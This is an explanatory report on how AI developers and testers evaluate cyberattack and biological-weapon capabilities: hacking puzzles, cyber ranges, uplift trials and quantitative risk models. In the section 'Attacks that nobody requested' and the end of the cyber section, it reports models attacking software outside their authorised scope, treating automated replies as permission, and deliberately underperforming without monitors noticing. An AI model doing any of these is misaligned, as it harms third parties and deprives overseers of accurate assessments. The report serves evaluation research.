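Developers usually simulate a cyberattack in steps of increasing realism. They start with short hacking puzzles, and if a model does well, they move on to cyber ranges. Some also test their strongest models on real software inside a laboratory. Developers screen models with puzzles first because the harder tests can take months to build and days to run.

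### Ten attempts at a simple puzzle

Meta begins with "capture the flag" puzzles, the same kind of test as DeepMind's 50 challenges. Meta counts a puzzle as simple if it has one target and minimal defences and takes only a few steps to solve. An example is breaking into a single vulnerable machine. The model gets no hints.

A "pass@10" score of 75% triggers Meta's provisional "high" rating and the realistic tests that follow. Pass@10 is the probability that a model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts.

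A model can fail about 87% of its attempts and still trigger the next stage of testing. If it has the same chance, p, of solving a puzzle on every attempt, the chance that all ten attempts fail is (1 − p)¹⁰. The model reaches the trigger when 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.75, which gives a p of about 0.13.

The score also doesn't show how reliable a model is. If Meta averages the results within a category, a model that always solves three of four puzzles and never solves the fourth scores 75%, the same as a model with a 13% chance at each of the four. An attacker would find the first model far more useful.

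A low trigger makes sense at this stage, because it is better for Meta to run some unnecessary tests than to risk releasing a dangerous model. The choice of ten attempts is harder to justify, because attackers differ in how often they can try. An attacker who could make 100 attempts would have a 75% chance of success with a model that solved the puzzle in only 1.4% of attempts. On a live network, the same attacker might get only one attempt before the defenders noticed. Ten attempts are also no better than one if the model keeps failing for the same reason, such as a missing tool.

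Meta's harder tests correspond to the outcomes in its framework. Cyber 1 covers ruinous attacks on organisations, and one example of a high-risk result is completing an attack on a realistic corporate network without triggering alerts from standard defences. Cyber 2 covers zero-day vulnerabilities, and one example of a high-risk result is a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software.

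Meta wants "reliable and consistent success" at this stage, but it scores the network test by pass@10 too and gives no percentage, so one success in ten attempts might be enough. That would not be reliable success, but it may still be the safer standard, since a criminal gang only has to get into a company once.

### Matching the test to the release

A model's results depend on what testers let it use, so Meta matches its tests to how it plans to release the model. If the model is for internal use, Meta tests the base model. If it will be released in Meta's own apps or through an interface for developers, Meta adds tools and a scaffold, software that lets a model run commands and work through many steps. If Meta plans to publish the weights or let customers train the model further, its testers also train the model on relevant tasks to estimate the most it could do.

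Testers generally switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do, then switch them on to measure how much of that ability users can still access. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59% chance of at least one success, though OpenAI has other safeguards that might block the attacker before the tenth request. When a model's weights are openly released, users can train the refusals out, so tests without safeguards are more realistic for such a model.

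Results also depend on how much computation the model can use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, limits its short cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) so that it can compare models over time. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within this limit. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

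Meta's policy is to give models a generous budget, up to the point where performance levels off or the model reaches the maximum length of text it can handle. Finding that point can take a lot of compute. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and expected that recent models would have done better with more.

### Attacks across a whole network

By late 2025, models were solving most of the puzzles in public tests. Scores on Cybench, a widely used set, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. But models still struggled in larger, less predictable environments, where they made mistakes that short puzzles give little opportunity for. They forgot how a network was laid out, drifted from the goal or failed to change course after reaching a dead end.

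A small chance of failure at each step also adds up over a long attack. A model that has a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps, and cannot retry any of them, would finish the whole sequence only 19% of the time.

AISI had already begun to build its own ranges. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that public puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and that they poorly represented the monitoring defenders use.

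One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. The model begins with access to the network and must then move across many machines. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. This attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

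AISI published its first results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, it added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. It then tested later OpenAI models on a harder range, Zero Energy, and published the results in December.

| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None, with 16 of 32 steps on average |
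| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10, with 22 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, excluding one interrupted run |
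| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With so few runs, small differences may be due to chance. Three successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with about 26% to 88%. The newer Mythos Preview may therefore be no better than GPT-5.5 at this attack. AISI's count for GPT-5.5 also changed, from two successes in the results covered by Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* to three in May.

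The number of steps completed can help explain a failure. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of Cooling Tower that involved ordinary computer systems. The model didn't get far enough to show how well it could attack industrial equipment, so AISI couldn't conclude that it was bad at this.

### A range with no planted route

In The Last Ones, the designers arranged weaknesses in the network into a route that a model could follow. They left no such route in Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections, protected by measures including a dedicated computer for administrators and software that detects attacks on individual machines. The models received only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research section's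 Windows systems.

This design tests whether a model can find a route that the designers didn't anticipate. However, a failure is hard to interpret at first, because nobody can be sure that the network is breakable. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures became much more informative once the Astra models had succeeded.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and didn't expect any model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

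These prices are relevant to Meta's requirement that an attack be much cheaper or faster than it would be without frontier AI. DeepMind's researchers assumed that a skilled attacker earns $500,000 a year, or about $250 an hour for a 2,000-hour year. At that rate, the 20 hours that AISI estimates for The Last Ones would cost around $5,000. GPT-6.2 Astra completed a harder range for a small fraction of that. The comparison is rough because it leaves out everything a criminal would need besides the model, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong.

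The result is weaker because a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login details. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI calling this "a position of assumed compromise". The runs are therefore good evidence of what the models could do once inside the network, but they don't do much to show that the models could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

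### Why OpenAI rated Astra as Critical

OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical three months before the Zero Energy results came out. A model can meet that threshold either by exploiting zero-days in many hardened systems or by carrying out new attacks from only a broad goal. OpenAI's published evidence mostly concerned the first condition.

OpenAI had already dropped its internal capture-the-flag puzzles because models scored too highly for the results to be useful. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have encountered some of these flaws in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead.

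OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra took control of the software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two zero-days. This is better evidence than the perfect score, because the model couldn't have memorised flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's security experts also set Astra to work on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but couldn't suggest ideas or steer its research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 additional AI agents.

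Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to find new flaws in the operating system and use one to gain greater privileges than its account was supposed to have.

Outside tests had more mixed results. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular hadn't planted any flaws or chosen a route for the model to follow. Astra found zero-days in products including a common browser and a widely used database system, although Irregular had disabled one of the browser's main protections. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully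 hardened targets.

Irregular rated the challenges in that test by predicting how hard each would be, but Astra solved 39% of the "hard" ones and only 30% of the "medium" ones. The ratings may reflect difficulty for people better than difficulty for models.

Whether this evidence meets OpenAI's threshold depends on what "many" and "hardened" mean. OpenAI's experts reported success against two hardened targets, which isn't many, and Irregular's finding about fully hardened ones counts against the rating. But Astra found serious flaws in phones and cloud databases. The evidence supports a Critical rating as a precaution better than it supports the claim that the threshold was literally met. Zero Energy later provided more direct evidence about attacks that begin with only a broad goal, though the models' head start limits what it can establish.

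None of these tests simulates a complete catastrophe. OpenAI's scenarios include an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. The tests show that Astra could help with difficult stages of such attacks, but OpenAI still has to judge whether an attacker could turn that help into a catastrophe.

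### Attacks that nobody requested

OpenAI also plans for the possibility that a model attacks something without a malicious user telling it to. To study this, testers have to examine everything the model did while pursuing its goal, not only whether it reached the goal.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 in a simulation that touched no live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The targeted software was outside the scope of the task, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity.

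Unclear instructions might explain some of this. After AISI rewrote them to state that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

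The difference between the models may also be partly due to skill. An attack counts as complete only if the model is both willing and able to finish it, so a less capable model could attempt as many attacks but complete fewer. Completion rates alone can't separate willingness from skill.

OpenAI's own tests seemed to show the opposite. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra was far more likely to stay within its authorised scope.

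Both results can be correct, because a model may learn to avoid one kind of forbidden shortcut and still take another. OpenAI based its test on the Hugging Face breach, so it was looking for behaviour similar to what had already gone wrong. OpenAI also warns in its system card that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, and AISI's result supports that warning.

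Internet access makes a simulation more realistic but less safe. In an earlier range exercise, AISI gave models live access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It told them which networks they could attack but not how they were allowed to use the internet, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions. AISI kept the internet off for Zero Energy, so the models lacked resources that a real attacker would have.

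### How well do the results carry over to real targets?

Cyber ranges differ from real attacks in ways that can make a model look either more or less dangerous.

| Difference from a real attack | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| No security team responds | Overstates the danger |
| The model pays no penalty for setting off alerts | Overstates it |
| The model starts with access to the network | Overstates it, unless the attacker already has access |
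| The designers planted a route through the network | Overstates it |
| Testers limit computation or use a simple scaffold | Understates it |
| No skilled person helps the model | Understates it |
| The network has no careless staff or neglected old systems | Probably understates it |
| The model recognises the test | Could do either |

The lack of defenders is probably the biggest reason to be cautious about the results. The Last Ones had no defenders, and Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody to investigate an alert or shut the attacker out. AISI had also turned off one set of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warning that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable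 security team.

In Irregular's tests of individual skills, Astra succeeded on every attempt at the challenges in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In evasion, or avoiding detection, it succeeded 52% of the time, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. These results suggest that models have improved least at evasion, which undefended ranges don't test, though there were only 22 challenges across the three areas.

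A model's speed could partly make up for poor evasion. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy, which would give a round-the-clock security team a reasonable chance to respond, but a company with nobody on duty overnight might not see the alerts until the attack was over. Meta's requirement that a model trigger no alerts could therefore understate the danger to poorly staffed organisations.

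Real networks could be harder or easier for a model to attack than the simulated one. Zero Energy was small and ran entirely on the company's own equipment, whereas most organisations use cloud services, which a model might find harder to attack. But real organisations also have outdated software and employees whom an attacker can deceive, and Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

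There is some evidence that the skills carry over to cloud systems. In an AISI case study, it cost less than £150 for a model to find a five-step route that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the route. This single case shows that models can find complicated routes outside a purpose-built range, but not how often they would succeed.

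Ranges also test the model without the people who would use it. AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, and it expects a person steering them could improve the results. A model that fails a range on its own could still give the criminal gang substantial uplift.

A model that recognises a simulation may attack more freely because it believes nothing is real, or behave more cautiously because it expects someone to be watching. AISI considers this the main limitation of its September findings and can't tell how large the effect was. Its review of the models' transcripts, together with earlier incidents, suggested only that the same behaviour could occur outside a simulation.

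When testers are measuring skill, the problem is instead that a model can hide an ability if it recognises the test. It can't easily fake a successful attack if the testers check the result and rule out shortcuts, so high scores are harder to dismiss than low ones. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on purpose, the model did so without the company's monitors detecting it. Meta's procedure is vulnerable to such underperformance because a low score on the simple puzzles can end the testing. Meta says it takes into account whether models can recognise tests and change their answers, but a model that hid its abilities at this stage might never face a realistic range.

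## How is a pathogen scenario simulated safely?

Testers can build a copy of a whole computer network, let a model attack it, and switch it off afterwards. Biological attacks have no equivalent, because a real pathogen is just as dangerous in a test, and a participant who succeeded would have made a weapon. Using only trained staff in a secure laboratory wouldn't solve the problem, since many scenarios concern unskilled people, who are the most likely to have an accident.

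Researchers therefore divide the scenario into parts and test them with safe substitutes. They mainly use four, and each leaves out something important.

| Substitute | What happens | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | A model answers questions about biology and laboratory work | Whether a person could use the answers |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge what they receive | What a novice would get from the model, or could find without it |
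| Written planning exercise | People plan an attack, and experts grade the plans | Whether the plans would work |
| Harmless laboratory task | People attempt safe work that needs similar skills | Getting the materials, and everything after the laboratory |

### Knowledge tests

Knowledge tests are the easiest of these to repeat, since a developer can run the same questions on every new model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with twelve other open-weight models, which anyone can download. On a test of practical work with human pathogens, all thirteen beat the human comparison score of 31%, which would put a person above the median expert. The models scored between 48% and 61%, and Beam scored highest. On a virology test without images, Beam scored 52% and human experts scored 21%.

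These tests used to help developers rule out danger, because a model that knew less than a biologist could hardly replace one. In an account published by METR (2026), a researcher who helped run a large laboratory trial notes that models now beat experts on most of the tests. But as with simple hacking puzzles, a high score is weaker evidence of danger than a low score is of safety.

Some researchers have also given the questions to people. Chan and colleagues report that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on eight sets of biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Scale Labs, which helped to run the study, says the novices with AI also beat trained experts on several of the tests. However, all the work took place on a computer, so a participant could do well by copying a correct answer without being able to act on it.

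### How a planning exercise works

Expert red-teaming, in which specialists question a model as an attacker might, is a good way to discover that the model can give a particular piece of dangerous help. But a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, as a specialist would. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, argue that red-teaming alone can't establish whether a model helps novices in general more than public tools do.

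Researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights instead used a written planning exercise with comparison groups. They tested an unreleased model on scenarios covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited more than 7,000 people and report 527 participants, although their group sizes add up to 531. The biology group had 139 participants, who needed to have passed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology but couldn't have a life sciences degree.

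Each participant received a profile, about a page long, of the life history, radicalisation and motives of the attacker they were to play. The biology attacker was a lone extremist with $7,500. The researchers chose the agent and the target, and set a goal of at least 100 casualties. Participants then planned the remaining stages, from acquiring resources through production and weaponisation to deployment, and explained how the attacker would stay safe and get past defences. Fixing the agent and target makes the plans easier to compare, but it removes two decisions that a novice might get wrong and a model might improve.

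The researchers divided the participants into three groups:

- The crossover group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second.
- The control group planned without the model and did not return for a second day.
- The treatment group planned with the model from the start, also for one day.

Participants without the model could use an ordinary search engine. The researchers could use these groups to estimate how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch, which they call generative uplift, and how much it helped them improve an existing plan, which they call revisionist uplift.

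At least two technical experts and two specialists in areas such as terrorism scored each plan, without knowing whether its author had used the model. The technical experts rated each stage for accuracy and completeness and estimated its chance of success. The other specialists estimated whether the attacker could carry out the practical side without the security services intervening. Both groups also judged the attack as a whole. If two scores were too far apart, another expert assessed the plan.

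The researchers counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant and equalled at least 10% of the rating scale. It also had to appear both when comparing plans written from scratch and when comparing original plans with revised ones.

By this standard, the model gave no material uplift in biology, the domain where the researchers saw the least uplift. Experts also thought the biological plans written with its help would probably fail. Their lowest average estimates were a 7% chance of delivering the weapon and a 2.6% chance of mass casualties. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon then trained the model against giving the kinds of help that had caused this uplift and updated the model's content filters. When retested, the model no longer crossed the thresholds.

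Experts rated the model's instruction as equal to or better than a specialist teacher's in 69% of the chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones, but the plans showed no material uplift in either domain. A red team that judged only the quality of the advice might have warned of a risk in both.

However, requiring uplift in both comparisons could hide a real danger. A model might greatly help people write a plan but do little for those who already have one, and an attacker may only need help writing one. The revision test, in contrast, could overstate the model's help. Nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so part of any improvement could be due to the extra day. Comparing the results with those of another group that revised using only a search engine would have shown how much.

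The scores are also predictions that nobody can check. An expert's estimate that a plan has a 7% chance of success may be far too high or too low, and there have been too few biological attacks to tell. Gupta and colleagues think this limit cannot be reduced, because researchers must not let anyone carry out the plans.

### Twenty people and no control group

Reflection AI's own planning exercise was much smaller, with twenty participants who had not studied science or technology and had at most an undergraduate education. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known, highly dangerous pathogen in a laboratory. Ten could use only Beam, and the other ten could use only Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. An expert then graded the plans against 14 indicators of whether they would work.

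Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers material biological uplift to novices.

That conclusion is much too strong for a trial of this size. If a model enabled one novice in ten to write a strong plan, there would still be about a 35% chance that nobody in a group of ten would manage it. Even if the true rate were 26%, all ten would fail about one time in twenty. If thousands of people were willing to attempt an attack, a success rate well below 10% could be alarming.

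The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show how much either model helped. The participant who scored 56 may have received a lot of help from Kimi K3, or may have been unusually capable. The participants were less qualified than the novices in Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds, who have a basic technical background, so low scores were more likely.

The trial compares Beam with a model that people can already download. This suits Reflection AI's decision rule, which considers how much risk Beam adds to what is already available. On that question, the result slightly favours Beam, whose users scored lower. But in a separate test Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biological requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. Refusals may partly explain the lower scores, and anyone who downloads Beam can try to train them out.

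Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant and that the trial included no laboratory work. It reasonably treats the result as one piece of evidence among several. Its argument that Beam adds little biological risk therefore depends mostly on the knowledge tests and the comparison with rival models.

### Choosing a harmless task

Researchers have to put people in a laboratory to find out whether they can follow a model's instructions. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory and drew up criteria for a good stand-in task. The most important criterion is that the materials, and anything a confused beginner is likely to make from them, must be harmless.

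The other criteria concern what researchers can learn:

- Few people should be able to complete the task without AI, or there will be no room for AI to help.
- The task should resemble work that the attacker in a specific scenario would do, with similar equipment.
- Participants should be able to attempt later parts even if they fail an earlier one.
- The result should depend as little as possible on an observer's opinion.

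In the pilot, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task using harmless materials. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time.

The AI group's total rose to four after a second attempt. The paper gives a total of three for the other group, although the results it reports for each attempt add up to only two. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, so these totals don't show what people could have done alone.

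Romero-Severson and colleagues think trials like this will rarely be large enough for meaningful significance tests. They would rather record in detail how people use AI and where it helps or misleads them. When they tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle audio and video, for example, it often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Observations like this can explain why a novice fails. But a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much help it gives, and a trial with ten people can't provide a reliable estimate.

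### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

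Participants used safe stand-ins to attempt five tasks that represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them safety training and told them what to achieve, but not how to do it or which materials to choose. They could try each task as often as they liked. Assessors didn't know which group had produced each result.

Four people with AI completed all three tasks in the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). There was no significant difference on the core sequence or on any individual task. But the AI group did better on four of the five tasks and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

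Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from novices being about a quarter less likely to succeed with AI to being 2.6 times as likely. Given the model's assumptions, there was an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

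The trial therefore neither demonstrates uplift nor rules it out. Before it began, the researchers assumed that about 19% of novices would complete the core sequence without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a near-doubling, from 6.6% to 12%.

The study was better at detecting larger effects, with a 73% chance of detecting an increase to about 17%. The combined estimate also makes an uplift of more than 2.6 times on a typical task unlikely. These results are useful evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that the models made no important difference.

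The statistical model behind the 1.4 figure puts the chance of completing the core sequence at about 1.3 times as high with AI, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the 1.4 figure across three tasks would wrongly suggest that AI nearly tripled that chance.

The difficulty of the tasks seems to have been part of the problem. Few people could complete the sequence without AI, as the Los Alamos criteria recommend, but few could complete it with AI either. Ideally, a task would be almost impossible without the model and manageable with it. Designers can't easily find such a task in advance, because they don't yet know how much the model helps.

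The trial also left out parts of the scenario, which made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But the trial may have understated the danger because participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine. A determined attacker might have months to practise, and other developers might build tools that make the model easier to use.

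### RAND's two conclusions

In a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some using only the internet and others using a language model as well. Gupta and colleagues report that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64), meaning that a difference at least as large would appear 64% of the time if the model had no effect. An OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants, published the same year, found at most a mild, non-significant improvement from GPT-4. Another RAND paper seems to disagree with the 2024 study about biological risk from AI.

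RAND's 2025 paper argued that assessments like these understate the danger, and that others have overstated the barrier of tacit knowledge.

The papers disagree partly because they address different questions. The 2024 study compared teams that had a model with teams that didn't. The 2025 paper considered whether models could describe the necessary steps in words, and whether a description in words would be enough. Both papers could be right if a model gave accurate instructions that a capable team would also have found online. The 2024 study also had too few teams to rule out a moderate effect, even for the models it tested, which dated from the summer of 2023.

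But they differ over how much people must learn by doing, and the evidence from Hong and colleagues partly supports each side. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells, a skill that people usually learn from a mentor and that the researchers had expected to be difficult. This fits the 2025 paper's argument that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than many experts assume.

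However, it doesn't show that AI removes the barrier. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. The models also made mistakes unrelated to hands-on skill. In the DNA assembly task, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and participants with AI were no more likely to request the correct ones than those without it. A novice may not recognize when a model's guidance is wrong, though experts may be able to get accurate guidance from it.

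### What trials can measure

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. According to the paper, a randomised trial can estimate the effect of a particular model on particular people doing a particular task at one point in time. Developers usually want to know something broader, such as what attackers could do with the model over the next few years, when people may be much better at using AI.

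A trial also covers only some routes to an attack, so a model that doesn't help with those may still help with others. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, who may be less motivated or more careful about breaking rules. Paying participants for success may narrow the gap, but it can't reproduce the motives of someone who wants to cause mass casualties.

AI trials have further problems that drug trials mostly avoid. A company can change its model during the trial without telling the researchers. People in the control group can often use AI secretly. In the Active Site trial, four of the 76 internet-only participants admitted to using it occasionally, though leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Participants also know whether they have AI, so their expectations may affect how hard they try.

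Researchers don't use "uplift" consistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that one RAND paper applies the term to any improvement in human performance, while AISI has used it for help with harmful tasks. Studies also use different comparison groups, which matters as much. The Los Alamos and Active Site trials compared AI with the internet, while Reflection AI compared two models. All three called the results uplift, but their figures aren't directly comparable.

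Large trials are also slow. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for more than a year, and four frontier models came out while it was running. Even so, the trial affected expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

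No laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. The largest trial used models from mid-2025, and the Los Alamos pilot used an older one. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's upper thresholds now make trials with skilled teams more important, but these would be even harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is hard to define when the scenario involves designing something new.

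The METR account proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for the releases in between. If a trial found a model more dangerous than expected, the company could tighten its safeguards. This seems a sensible compromise for a model that people use through a company's own service, provided the risk in the meantime is tolerable. It doesn't work for an open-weight model such as Beam, because the company can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

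## How does a scenario become a risk estimate?

A test of a model covers only part of an attack, and a company deciding whether to release the model also needs some idea of how many attacks there will be and how much damage they will do. SaferAI's researchers put the pieces together by multiplying four factors:

Expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

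Murray, Barrett and colleagues make a separate calculation, called a risk model, for each of their nine cyber scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that they count actors and attempts separately because AI could affect the two for different reasons. Easier or more profitable attacks might attract new criminals, while automation might let existing criminals attack more often.

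Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase | Share of the total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 120 | 20% | 17% |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 15 | 50% | 37% |
| Probability of success | 10% | 15% | 50% | 37% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 10% | 9% |
| Expected yearly harm | $100 million | $297 million | 197% | 100% |

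Total harm nearly triples, even though no factor rises by more than half. Someone who measured only the probability of success would have predicted harm of $150 million, about half the real figure.

The last column uses SaferAI's method to divide the overall increase among the factors. The individual increases can't be added because the factors are multiplied together. SaferAI instead uses Shapley values, a technique from game theory, which here amounts to comparing the logarithms of the increases. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the shares add up to 100%.

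An attacker must complete every stage in the risk model, so the probability of success is itself a product. Each factor is the chance of completing a stage for an attacker who has completed the one before. Three stages with chances of 50%, 40% and 50% give the 10% in the example. If AI raises the first chance to 60% and the second to 50%, the probability of success rises to 15%.

### From benchmark scores to the four factors

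The researchers first estimate what each factor would be without AI, using crime statistics, incident reports and case studies that mostly predate criminals' widespread use of AI. An expert then reviews the estimates. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues gave one cybersecurity expert twelve baseline probabilities. They had falsified three of these, along with the reasoning behind them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and honest mistakes may be more plausible than planted ones.

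Next they need evidence about what AI adds. Uplift studies go out of date too quickly, so SaferAI uses benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that anyone can run on a new model. The researchers wanted benchmarks that were respected, relevant to real attacks and still too hard for the best models. They also wanted tasks they could rank by difficulty. They considered about two dozen and kept two:

- Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag puzzles. Its measure of difficulty is how long the fastest human team took to solve each one.
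- BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. The model has to find, exploit or patch them.

For each factor, one of these benchmarks supplied the five tasks used in the Delphi study. The experts assumed that a model able to solve a given task could also solve all the easier ones but would usually fail at harder ones. An expert might put the chance of success at 11% if the model could solve only the easiest task, 15% if it could solve the third and 30% if it could solve the hardest. Once the experts have answered, anyone can look up the estimate for a new model's score without convening another panel.

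The weakest step is the expert's inference from benchmark tasks to real crimes. The gap is widest for phishing, because neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people. Estimators had to infer a model's ability to write a convincing fraudulent email from its ability to hack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that different models don't always solve the tasks in the same order, so a single score can't fully measure what a model can do.

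### Carrying uncertainty into the total

SaferAI builds each risk model as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable is a node. An arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities at the second depend on the state of the first. Arrows run from the benchmark scores to the number of actors, the damage per success and the other estimates. If a user enters a higher score, the estimates that depend on it change, and so does the total.

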